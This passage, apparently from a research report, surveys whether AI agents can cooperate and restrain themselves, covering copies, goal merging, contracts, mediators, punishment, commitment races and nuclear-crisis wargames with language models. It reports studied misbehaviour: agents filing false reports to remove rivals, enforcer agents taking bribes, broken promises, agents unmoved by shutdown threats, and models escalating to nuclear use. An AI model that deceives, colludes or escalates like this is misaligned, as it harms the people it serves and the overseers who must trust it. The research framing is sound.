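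More capable models may be more willing to cooperate with copies. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents that plan optimally settle on stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Each agent predicts its own future actions as well as everyone else's, so its decision to cooperate is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. In the one-shot games described earlier, more reasoning often led to more defection, but those models generally had no reason to think that their partners reasoned as they did.

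Training can push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after learning by trial and error in prisoner's dilemmas against its own copy. This is probably because the two copies vary their choices separately during training. When one defects while the other cooperates, the defector scores higher, so the training makes defection more common. Developers who train agents on ordinary competitive tasks might therefore unintentionally make those agents less willing to cooperate with copies.

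### Merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could solve coordination problems by ceasing to be separate agents, which would leave nobody to defect. Two AIs with different goals would jointly build a successor whose goal is a compromise between theirs, verify that it has this goal, and hand over their resources to it. Alternatively, each could rewrite its own goal as the same compromise.

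Suppose two AIs control 50 units of resources each and spend 20 of them guarding against the other. That leaves each with 30 for its own goal. A merged successor doesn't need to guard against either, so it can spend 50 on each goal. Humans have managed only rough versions of such a merger. Noble families arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts, but they couldn't choose their heirs' values.

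Dai's proposal to merge AIs' goals suits systems with a formula that scores every possible outcome, because two such formulas can be combined into one. Present AI systems have no explicit formula of this kind, and a language model's behaviour also changes with its instructions. Two models could write down a compromise, but they would struggle to verify that their successor had adopted it rather than just learned to recite it.

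Merging is also an awkward solution to an AI race because it involves building a successor. In Salib's argument, an AI refuses to build a successor because it can't align one with its own goals. To merge, two AIs would have to align a successor with both their goals, and if they could do that, they would no longer have Salib's reason for restraint. Merging might be more useful for dividing a resource than for slowing AI development.

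Critics of Dai's idea have also argued that agents with identical goals can still coordinate badly, as the pairs of AI programmers in CooperBench did. Dai replied that most of the difficulty of coordinating in the real world seems to come from differences in values. He also expects competition to favour AI designs that coordinate well, because doing so is a large advantage.

### How many players?

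If agents don't merge, restraint depends partly on how many of them have to hold back. Salib expects this number to be small at first. Salib estimated in 2024 that several dozen human-run laboratories could make breakthroughs in machine learning, while no known AI could improve itself. The first AI that could would have no others like it to coordinate with, and perhaps only a few would follow soon after. But people would probably keep building more, and Salib accepts that coordination might break down as their number grew.

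Copying could quickly increase the number of agents, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it exists, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Copies with the same instructions and information may behave almost like a single player. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation mostly had similar tasks, which may be one reason why some gave up their own runs for the group.

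Copies can also end up on opposite sides. For example, two companies in a lawsuit might each hire an agent that runs on the same model. Even a small difference in instructions can matter, as it did in the fishing simulation when one profit-seeking agent joined a group of GPT-4o agents.

In theory, larger groups don't always need to be more similar to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues used a public goods game in which every unit contributed returns half a unit to each of three players. If each other player copies your choice with probability *s*, contributing a unit brings you 0.5 + *s* units. When *s* is above 50%, that is more than the unit you gave up, and the threshold is the same in their two-player dilemma. Yet most models cooperated less in this game than in the two-player one. Claude stopped cooperating altogether, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only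 Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards.

Agents have to be much more similar if a single defector can ruin the outcome for everyone. If nine other agents each have a 95% chance of copying your choice, the chance that all nine do is 63%. With 99 others, it is 0.6%.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games without communication, telling them only that the other players ran on the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did better than the standard equilibrium prediction. In games with four to six agents and three possible actions, the researchers tested only small open models, and almost all of them did worse than predicted. Stronger models might do better.

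### The cost of sameness

Copies have trouble when they need to act differently. In two-player games that rewarded choosing different actions, several of the smaller models in the same study came close to the worst possible result because both copies kept making the same choice. Restraint can require different roles too. If a group of fishers needs one member to stay ashore and watch for cheating, identical agents with no way to decide who stays might all volunteer or all go fishing.

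Copies also make the same mistakes, which is sometimes an advantage. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 97% chance that at least one of twenty actors with independent errors would wrongly go ahead. If all twenty share an error, the chance falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. But if the shared error leads one to go ahead, all twenty will.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many defectors the group can survive. Suppose 700 agents share a resource that would survive ten defectors, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of defecting. The average number of defectors is 0.7 whether or not the agents are alike. If the agents choose independently, there is almost no chance that more than ten will defect. If they always make the same choice, there is a 0.1% chance that all 700 will defect, leaving no one to notice or punish the defection.

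A single misleading prompt or persuasive argument might trigger the same failure in every copy. Using models from several companies would give only partial protection, because different companies' models often make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks, according to research cited by Kundu and colleagues.

The similarity that helps agents cooperate may also make them worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 276 pairings of 23 open models. Pairs that represented text more similarly inside their networks did better in cooperative games, but their creative work was less original. The study didn't test error-checking, but agents that produce fewer new ideas together may also raise fewer objections. In the energy experiment, four copies of the same model shared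 each reserve, so no group had an agent with more cautious habits to make up for the others' overuse.

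## Enforcement: contracts, mediators, reputation and punishment

Agents that don't think alike and can't bind themselves through their own code may still show restraint if something outside them makes defection unprofitable. People rely on the prospect of future dealings, reputation, courts and fines to discourage defection. Researchers have begun to test similar mechanisms on LLM agents.

### Four ways to change the game

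The simplest way to enforce cooperation is to repeat the game. Suppose two players in the usual prisoner's dilemma have an 80% chance of another round after each one, which makes five rounds on average. Both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for good. A player who always cooperates earns 2 points a round, for an expected total of 10. A player who defects at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, for a total of 7. With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good as defection whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more.

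Reputation extends this to players who keep changing partners. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, but later partners can see the defector's record and refuse to cooperate.

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following rules that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, delegating gets you the same payoff as defecting. Delegating therefore never leaves you worse off than playing for yourself. Programs that read each other's code have a similar effect, but with a mediator the players only have to trust the mediator.

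Players can also sign a contract with payments. Suppose anyone who defects owes the other player 2 points. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1.

| What you get | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
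| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, cooperating earns you one point more than defecting whatever your partner does, so you don't need to trust them. Any payment above 1 point is enough. But the contract needs somebody who can take the payment from a defector who refuses to hand it over.

### Six models under each device

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these devices across four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers can each gain by undercutting the other, until both charge the lowest price.

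The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted them to maximise their own points and ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

In the games with a mediator or a contract, the models proposed their own designs, one per player, and voted for all the proposals they approved of. Each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

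The researchers also simulated selection over 1,000 steps, starting with equal numbers of each model and making those that earned more points more common. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated fully.

| Device | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
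| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every device except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation equally well, so the differences come from how the models used them. Contracts may have done best because they require the least reasoning. Once a good contract is in force, a player only has to compare two payoffs, whereas in a repeated game it has to predict how its partner will react.

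Repetition also worked less well with three players than with two. It achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public goods game, where a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the other contributor. Contracts achieved 88% in the public goods game, since a payment can target the free-rider alone. An AI race has more than two participants, so this favours contracts.

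The most hopeful result is that, with a mediator, a contract or repeated interaction, competition removed the models that missed the benefits of cooperating. GPT-4o's reasoning, for example, sometimes identified delegating as the best choice, but the model still picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable". Without any of these devices, competition removed the few remaining cooperators, much as exploitative strategies took over in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

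These results are an upper limit on what agents could achieve elsewhere, because the game enforced every contract automatically and at no cost. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every device, as it does with open code.

### When a longer record doesn't help

Reputation did much worse than repetition, and a fuller record did worse than a short one. The second result is surprising because, in theory, reputation works better with more detail. Suppose agent A defects against B because B cheated C. A short record shows only that A defected, so the next partner may punish A for punishing a cheat. A fuller record also shows what B had done, so later partners can tell punishment from cheating.

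The models made little use of this information. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history at all. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time, so one defection can set off a chain of others. The researchers suggest that models may also struggle with long histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the record under the fuller form of reputation covered four rounds instead of two, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41.

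The disadvantage of fuller records may not appear in further tests. Most of the gap came from the trust game, and when the researchers varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did better in two of the five versions.

People may handle reputation better than the models. In a 2001 experiment, people tended to give more when the return would come from someone other than the person they had helped, the opposite of the models' pattern. The comparison is loose because the experiment tested whether people who had received help passed it on to others, not whether they rewarded a good record. People also seem to prefer simple rules about a partner's last action to judgements about the partner's past partners, so they may share the models' difficulty with long records.

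### Contracts that agents negotiate

In CoopEval, a contract only had to attach payments to a few possible moves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested agents that negotiated over a longer task. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and both have a few green chips for the start and the goal. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over.

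The players could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing made them keep these promises. Six models each played 80 boards against a copy of itself. On average, they broke 32% of the promises that came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code that transferred chips automatically, and a player who couldn't deliver a chip scored zero. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model decided whether it covered each move.

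Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players reached the goal in 46% of those games with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered every square the players needed. But players with an ordinary-language contract often declined further deals because they thought the contract was enough. An incomplete restraint agreement could do similar harm if its members stopped negotiating about what it left out.

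The benefits also depended on who needed the deal. On some boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A company or country that expects to win an AI race is in a similar position, and it has little reason to sign a contract that helps only its rivals.

In a third version, players could promise each other part of the points they earned for finishing, which could give the stronger player a reason to sign. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one of the players. Stronger players who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal. So contracts may make restraint possible between unequal parties, but on terms that reflect their bargaining power.

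### Rewards instead of punishments

Groups without formal contracts can enforce a norm by punishing members who break it. In the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, members who chose the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens a round, which they could keep or spend to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target 1.

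People in the original human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and the most cooperative ones hardly punished at all. Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time but punished only 6 times for every 100 rewards. The reasoning model o1-mini joined that group only 28% of the time.

Rewards are an expensive way to deter free-riding. In a full group of seven, each contributed token returned 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to its giver, so an agent that kept all 20 of its tokens gained about 15.4. If each of the other six members spent one token on punishing it, the agent would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. To make contributing equally attractive through rewards, the other members would have to spend more than 15 tokens on that agent every round. An effective threat of punishment costs almost nothing because members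 rarely have to carry it out.

Models that readily contribute may not need threats. Groups of Llama agents did well with rewards alone, probably because the agents tended to contribute anyway. But rewards this small would not restrain a member that acted only to maximize its own tokens.

Models may also respond less to punishment than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round of a public goods game by about 12 tokens. The same option slightly lowered LLM agents' contributions, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size. The agents also did not seem to retaliate, since the punishment they received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment they gave in the next. The comparison is rough because the models and the people had different set-ups.

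Agreeing on a rule may matter more than the penalty for breaking it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had groups of LLM agents share a fish stock for up to 50 rounds. Nobody told the agents how their catches affected the stock or their later income. They could pay to punish each other, see how well others were doing, and propose and vote on a common rule.

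When agents running on three of the models could vote on a rule but couldn't learn from more successful agents, their groups lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from others but not vote lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2. Learning from successful agents can backfire because the agents that do best in the short run may be the ones that overfish. But voting didn't help every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone.

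Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in a separate simulation with simple rule-based agents, where the fish stock collapsed sooner without it. Their study therefore does not show whether punishment helped the language models.

### False reports and bribes

Agents can also turn an enforcement system against its purpose. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competitions in which agents could report each other for breaking rules, and any report removed its target. They prepared half of the agents in each group to behave well, by fine-tuning their model on good advice and secure code or by giving it a friendly prompt. For the other half, they fine-tuned the same model on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as bad medical advice, or told it to win at all costs.

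The agents fine-tuned on harmful material broke more rules than the well-behaved agents. In two of the three settings, they also filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so. As a result, the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

The exception was a fishery, where most of their reports were accurate, probably because agents there gained less from false accusations. A company competing for customers benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most when those who take too many fish are removed. AI developers in a race resemble the competing companies, so a restraint agreement between them would have to guard against false accusations.

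Ye and Steinhardt found that enforcement worked better when the system scored each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best system removed half as many well-behaved agents as the simple one while catching the same share of offenders.

A central enforcer avoids some of these problems but can take bribes. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) ran 4,320 public goods games with groups of five GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 agents. Each group had a leader who could fine the other members. In some games, members could also pay the leader privately.

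GPT leaders gave smaller fines to free-riders who offered a payment. Leaders whose only goal was their own payoff fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points when offered nothing and 1.8 when offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first fined them an average of 2.3 points when offered nothing and 0.7 when offered a payment. Allowing payments lowered the group's earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions.

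Claude rarely offered bribes as a group member, but as a leader it had trouble setting fines at the right level. A fine in this game destroys points instead of passing them to the victims, so heavy fines can destroy more points than the resulting cooperation adds. When payments were impossible, groups whose Claude leader was told to put the group first earned 66 points a round, compared with 83 under self-interested leaders. A group in which nobody contributed or was fined would earn 50.

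Baltaji and Varshney tested whether publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines would curb bribery. Each group included a scripted member who never contributed and offered the leader one point a round. Disclosure lowered the group's earnings by between 4% and 15% in five of the six combinations of model and leader's instructions, and made no significant difference in the sixth. In the GPT groups, the other members' offers to the leader rose at least ninefold. They could see that a free-rider was getting away with it but could not replace the leader. Transparency may work better where members can vote a corrupt enforcer out.

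### Identities that agents can discard

In most of these experiments, an agent could not escape its record of past behavior, but it might be able to outside the laboratory. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs.

With an 80% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent that always cooperates can expect 10 points. If it could defect, take a new name and meet another trusting partner every round, it would get 3 points each time, or 15 in all. A large enough fee for each new identity would remove this advantage. An agent that pays a fee of *f* once and then cooperates gets 10 − *f*, while one that buys a new identity every round gets 15 − 5*f*, so cooperating is better if *f* is above 1.25. But honest newcomers would have to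 pay the fee too.

An owner can also build up trust with one well-behaved agent and then run a thousand copies of it with different instructions. Partners could respond by holding every copy responsible for what any of them does. Each defection would then hurt the developer much more, but this would also punish customers who had done nothing wrong.

Tying an agent's record to its owner solves much of the problem of disposable identities, because a large company can't change its identity as easily as an agent can. The parties to a pact on AI development would be a few well-known companies and governments, so disposable identities are a more serious problem for everyday dealings between agents than for restraint in an AI race.

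### Who pays the penalty?

Most agents have no money of their own, so their owners pay the fines. If an agent faithfully pursues its owner's interests, fining the owner works much like fining the agent. It also gives the owner a reason to choose careful agents and supervise them, as employers have when they are liable for what their staff do.

A fine on the owner does less to deter an agent with goals of its own, like the agents in Salib's argument. The threat of being shut down or retrained might deter it more. But the threat of shutdown would not deter an agent that doesn't mind being shut down, and its owner could start another copy the next day.

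The owner's wealth also limits the penalty. If breaking a pact is worth 100 to a company and monitors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 200 to deter it. A company worth 50 can't pay that. A small developer with little to lose may therefore be the hardest to deter, although it is less likely to have the computing power for a dangerous project.

Somebody also has to do the enforcing, and each member would rather leave the burden to others. Ostrom described this problem for people who share a resource. AI agents could reduce it by monitoring members and judging disputes with far fewer resources. Developers could also build agents that punish violations no matter how much they lose by it, so that nobody has to be persuaded each time. But the experiments on false reports and bribes suggest that such agents would need supervision themselves, and somebody would have to take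 on that work too.

### Pacts between states

Within one country, the government can enforce a pact between companies by inspecting them, fining them and, if necessary, closing a data centre. No outside body now enforces contracts on AI development between rival states. AI systems could draft such a contract, watch for breaches and judge disputes, but they couldn't collect a payment from a powerful state that refused to pay.

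A third party would already hold a deposit placed in escrow, but the deposit may be too small to outweigh the benefit of a decisive lead. A mediator would need control over both states' data centres, which is far more than the models in CoopEval gave up when they delegated a single move.

States can still rely on repetition, since they deal with each other for decades and can retaliate in trade or by resuming their own AI programmes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, repetition can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. But a state that expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking the pact may think its rival will never be able to punish it.

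Dividing a pact into small steps would make violations less likely. If two states agreed to hold back for a month at a time, a state that broke the pact would gain only a month's progress before the other noticed and responded. This works only if monitors detect violations within the month and a month's lead is not decisive. The faster AI research advances, the shorter the steps would have to be.

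## When greater ability makes restraint harder

Agents that can make binding commitments can escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can commit to holding back if the other does. However, the same ability can leave everyone worse off in games where the actors agree that somebody should hold back but disagree about who, or by how much.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing.

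| What you get | Other driver yields | Other driver holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3 | 2 |
| Hold firm | 4 | 0 |

Each driver does best by yielding if the other holds firm and holding firm if the other yields. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one driver yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each driver yields at random two-thirds of the time, so they crash in one game out of nine and average about 2.67 points each.

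Now suppose one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can then get only 2 by yielding or 0 by crashing, so she yields, and the first driver gets 4. But if both do this at the same moment, they crash, so deciding whether to commit early is also a game of chicken.

An AI race can be a game of chicken. In the earlier model of two countries, suppose each puts the risk from its own rush at 20%. Each would then value rushing alone at 0.8, joint restraint at 0.675 and holding back alone at 0.2. Suppose also that both rushing at once would be so dangerous that it was worth only 0.1. A country that publicly bound itself to rush could then make its rival hold back, but if both did so, they would get the worst outcome.

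### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would leave it worse off, and threatens others when it expects them to give in. Each agent therefore wants to make a binding commitment before the others do.

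An agent's knowledge when it commits matters more than the exact time it commits. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment will adapt to it, as the rival wants, so agents have a reason to commit before they learn much about each other. They would gain as a group by learning more first, but each gains individually by committing early, so Kokotajlo expects them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise.

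People are partly safe from this problem because they are bad at binding themselves to a course of action. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could ignore the threat because she couldn't carry it out. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to carry out an equally foolish threat.

### Who gives up how much?

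Actors who all want a pact still have to agree on its terms. Suppose two developers negotiate a pact that limits them to a combined 100 units of computing power. Developer A could use all 100, but B could use at most 50. Each values the pact by the units it gets, and having no pact is worth 0 to both.

Economists have several rules for a fair division. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two developers' gains, which here gives each an equal allowance of 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33, which amounts to an equal percentage cut for each.

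Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, A and B, that each commit to punishing bullying but use different rules to decide what counts as bullying. A insists on 67 units and B on 50. Their demands total 117, more than there is to divide, so they reach no pact and each punishes the other for being unreasonable.

Agents may also use threats to get better terms. Agent A could bind itself to race unless it gets 90 units. If agent B cares only about consequences, it will accept 10 units because the alternative is nothing, and A loses little by making a threat that works. Credible commitments can stabilise agreements, as Leskelä points out, but they also make threats more effective.

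Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Torges's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a catastrophe. Even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have needed to settle on one of many possible deals. Any rule for choosing between the deals would have favoured one side, so they would have had to bargain over the rule as well.

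Training AI systems separately may make it harder for them to agree. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Torges cites research in which the average offer was usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems from different companies could likewise learn different ideas of what offer is acceptable. They could also learn different beliefs about threats, so that one system takes another's serious threat for a bluff.

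### Agreeing before the systems meet

Torges therefore wants developers to coordinate before their systems have to bargain. Developers could build a single system together or train separate systems to bargain in compatible ways, for example by giving them the same guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. An agreement to make systems compatible would need little enforcement, because a developer that broke it would risk a conflict that hurt its own interests too.

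Torges thinks developers can agree more easily than their successors because the developers know less. Suppose the two developers choose a rule before they know which of them will be able to use 100 units. Under equal allowances, each will get 50. Under equal percentage cuts, each has an even chance of getting 67 or 33, which also averages 50. Neither has a reason to fight over which rule they choose, and both want to avoid having no rule.

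This argument applies better to the bargaining habits of future AI systems than to a pact today on slowing down. Companies already know roughly who is ahead and who has the most computing power, so they can tell which terms would favour them. Torges also accepts that developers may fail to agree. In a close race, each developer may have fixed its system's design before seeing what the other has chosen. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for better terms.

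### Making failure less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever their original strategies. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before.

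Chicken shows why the players need to keep bargaining in the same way as before. Suppose they pad their cars, so that a crash gives each player 1 point instead of 0. If both commit to yielding two-thirds of the time, as they did before, their average score rises from 2.67 to 2.78. Without that commitment, they yield only half the time in the new equilibrium because holding firm is less risky. They then crash in a quarter of games, and their average score falls to 2.5.

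One way to do this is with a surrogate goal. Suppose a developer fears that a rival will demand concessions by threatening its data centre. The developer could design its negotiating AI to protect a worthless heap of scrap as strongly as the data centre, and to give in equally readily to threats against either. If the scrap is easier to destroy, the rival will threaten that instead. The rival's bargaining power stays about the same, but if talks fail, the developer loses only scrap.

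Another way is a renegotiation program, which makes the agent's usual demands but proposes a less harmful outcome if those demands lead to conflict. If both agents use such programs and propose the same outcome, they accept it. For example, two developers that failed to agree on a slowdown might still agree not to sabotage each other's data centres.

These methods don't require agents to agree on what is fair, but the agents must choose the same improvement, and each must trust that the other won't demand more because conflict has become less harmful. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Even a successful safe Pareto improvement may only limit the damage when a pact fails, without making the pact more likely.

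Agents could also make revocable commitments. Each might demand 60% of a resource unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Two such agents could then back down and negotiate again. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, others can exploit a revocable demand. A rival that binds itself irrevocably to 60% can expect the flexible agent to settle for 40%. A cooling-off period for all agents would remove this advantage, provided no agent could secretly bind itself in advance.

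### Would smarter agents avoid the race?

One reply is that very capable agents would foresee a commitment race and stay out of it, perhaps by making greedy demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the other agent gains nothing by demanding $6, however early it commits.

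This policy deters an agent that understands it and only wants more money. But an agent will still demand $6 if it sincerely considers that fair or has already committed to demanding it. Both agents will then get nothing about one time in six. That may be acceptable in a sale, but not in a negotiation whose failure could lead to war or human extinction.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

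An agent could also make a foolish commitment before it is wise enough to understand the problem, or its developers could make that mistake for it. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, and so prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given substantial context.

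### Less time for second thoughts

Capable agents may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers totaled 43 hours. AI systems could go through as many arguments in minutes, which would leave human mediators little chance to propose a compromise.

Speed is less dangerous if agents can also verify each other's commitments quickly. Suppose two agents each plan to commit at a random moment within the same 24 hours, unless they first see that the other has done so. If verifying a commitment takes an hour, there is an 8% chance that both commit before either can verify the other's commitment. If the 24 hours shrink to two and verification still takes an hour, the chance rises to 75%. Cutting the verification time to five minutes brings it back to 8%.

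There is little direct evidence about the effect of speed. A 2021 study cited by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. But the result may reflect effects of automation other than speed, and the study predates today's language models.

### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's move and announced what they would do. They then chose their actual moves at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

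At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Eight options involved a concession, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions and 27% of explicit conditional threats.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In its eight games with a deadline, it won six and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight. Near the end of one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and an agent that expects no future dealings has no reason to hold back for their sake.

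Being trustworthy did not always lead to peace either. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but both fit the theory, since a credible threat and a credible promise of restraint have opposite effects.

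However, the design favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One scenario included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the scoring had no equivalent of the 3 points each driver gets in chicken when both yield. The games are therefore better evidence of how models behave in a contest than of whether they can restrain themselves together. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions, and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios they came with.

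*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects to the simulated accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one, never a milder one. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars happened because an accident replaced a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its moves. This is compatible with the 95% figure because games averaged about 31 moves. If each move independently had a 10% chance of reaching that level, 96% of games of that length would reach it at least once. In a real pact, a small chance of defection at each decision also adds up over many decisions.

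In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would act. They suspect that models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. If so, better training material might help. Payne's results still matter for human decisions because militaries already use AI to advise strategists, as Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

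### Later tests

A larger test found less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation most often (58%), but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often (1.9%).

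These were single questions with no opponent and no score, so they show how models respond to a crisis but not whether two models would drive each other to escalate. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions. A rival would find it hard to rely on the restraint of a model this inconsistent.

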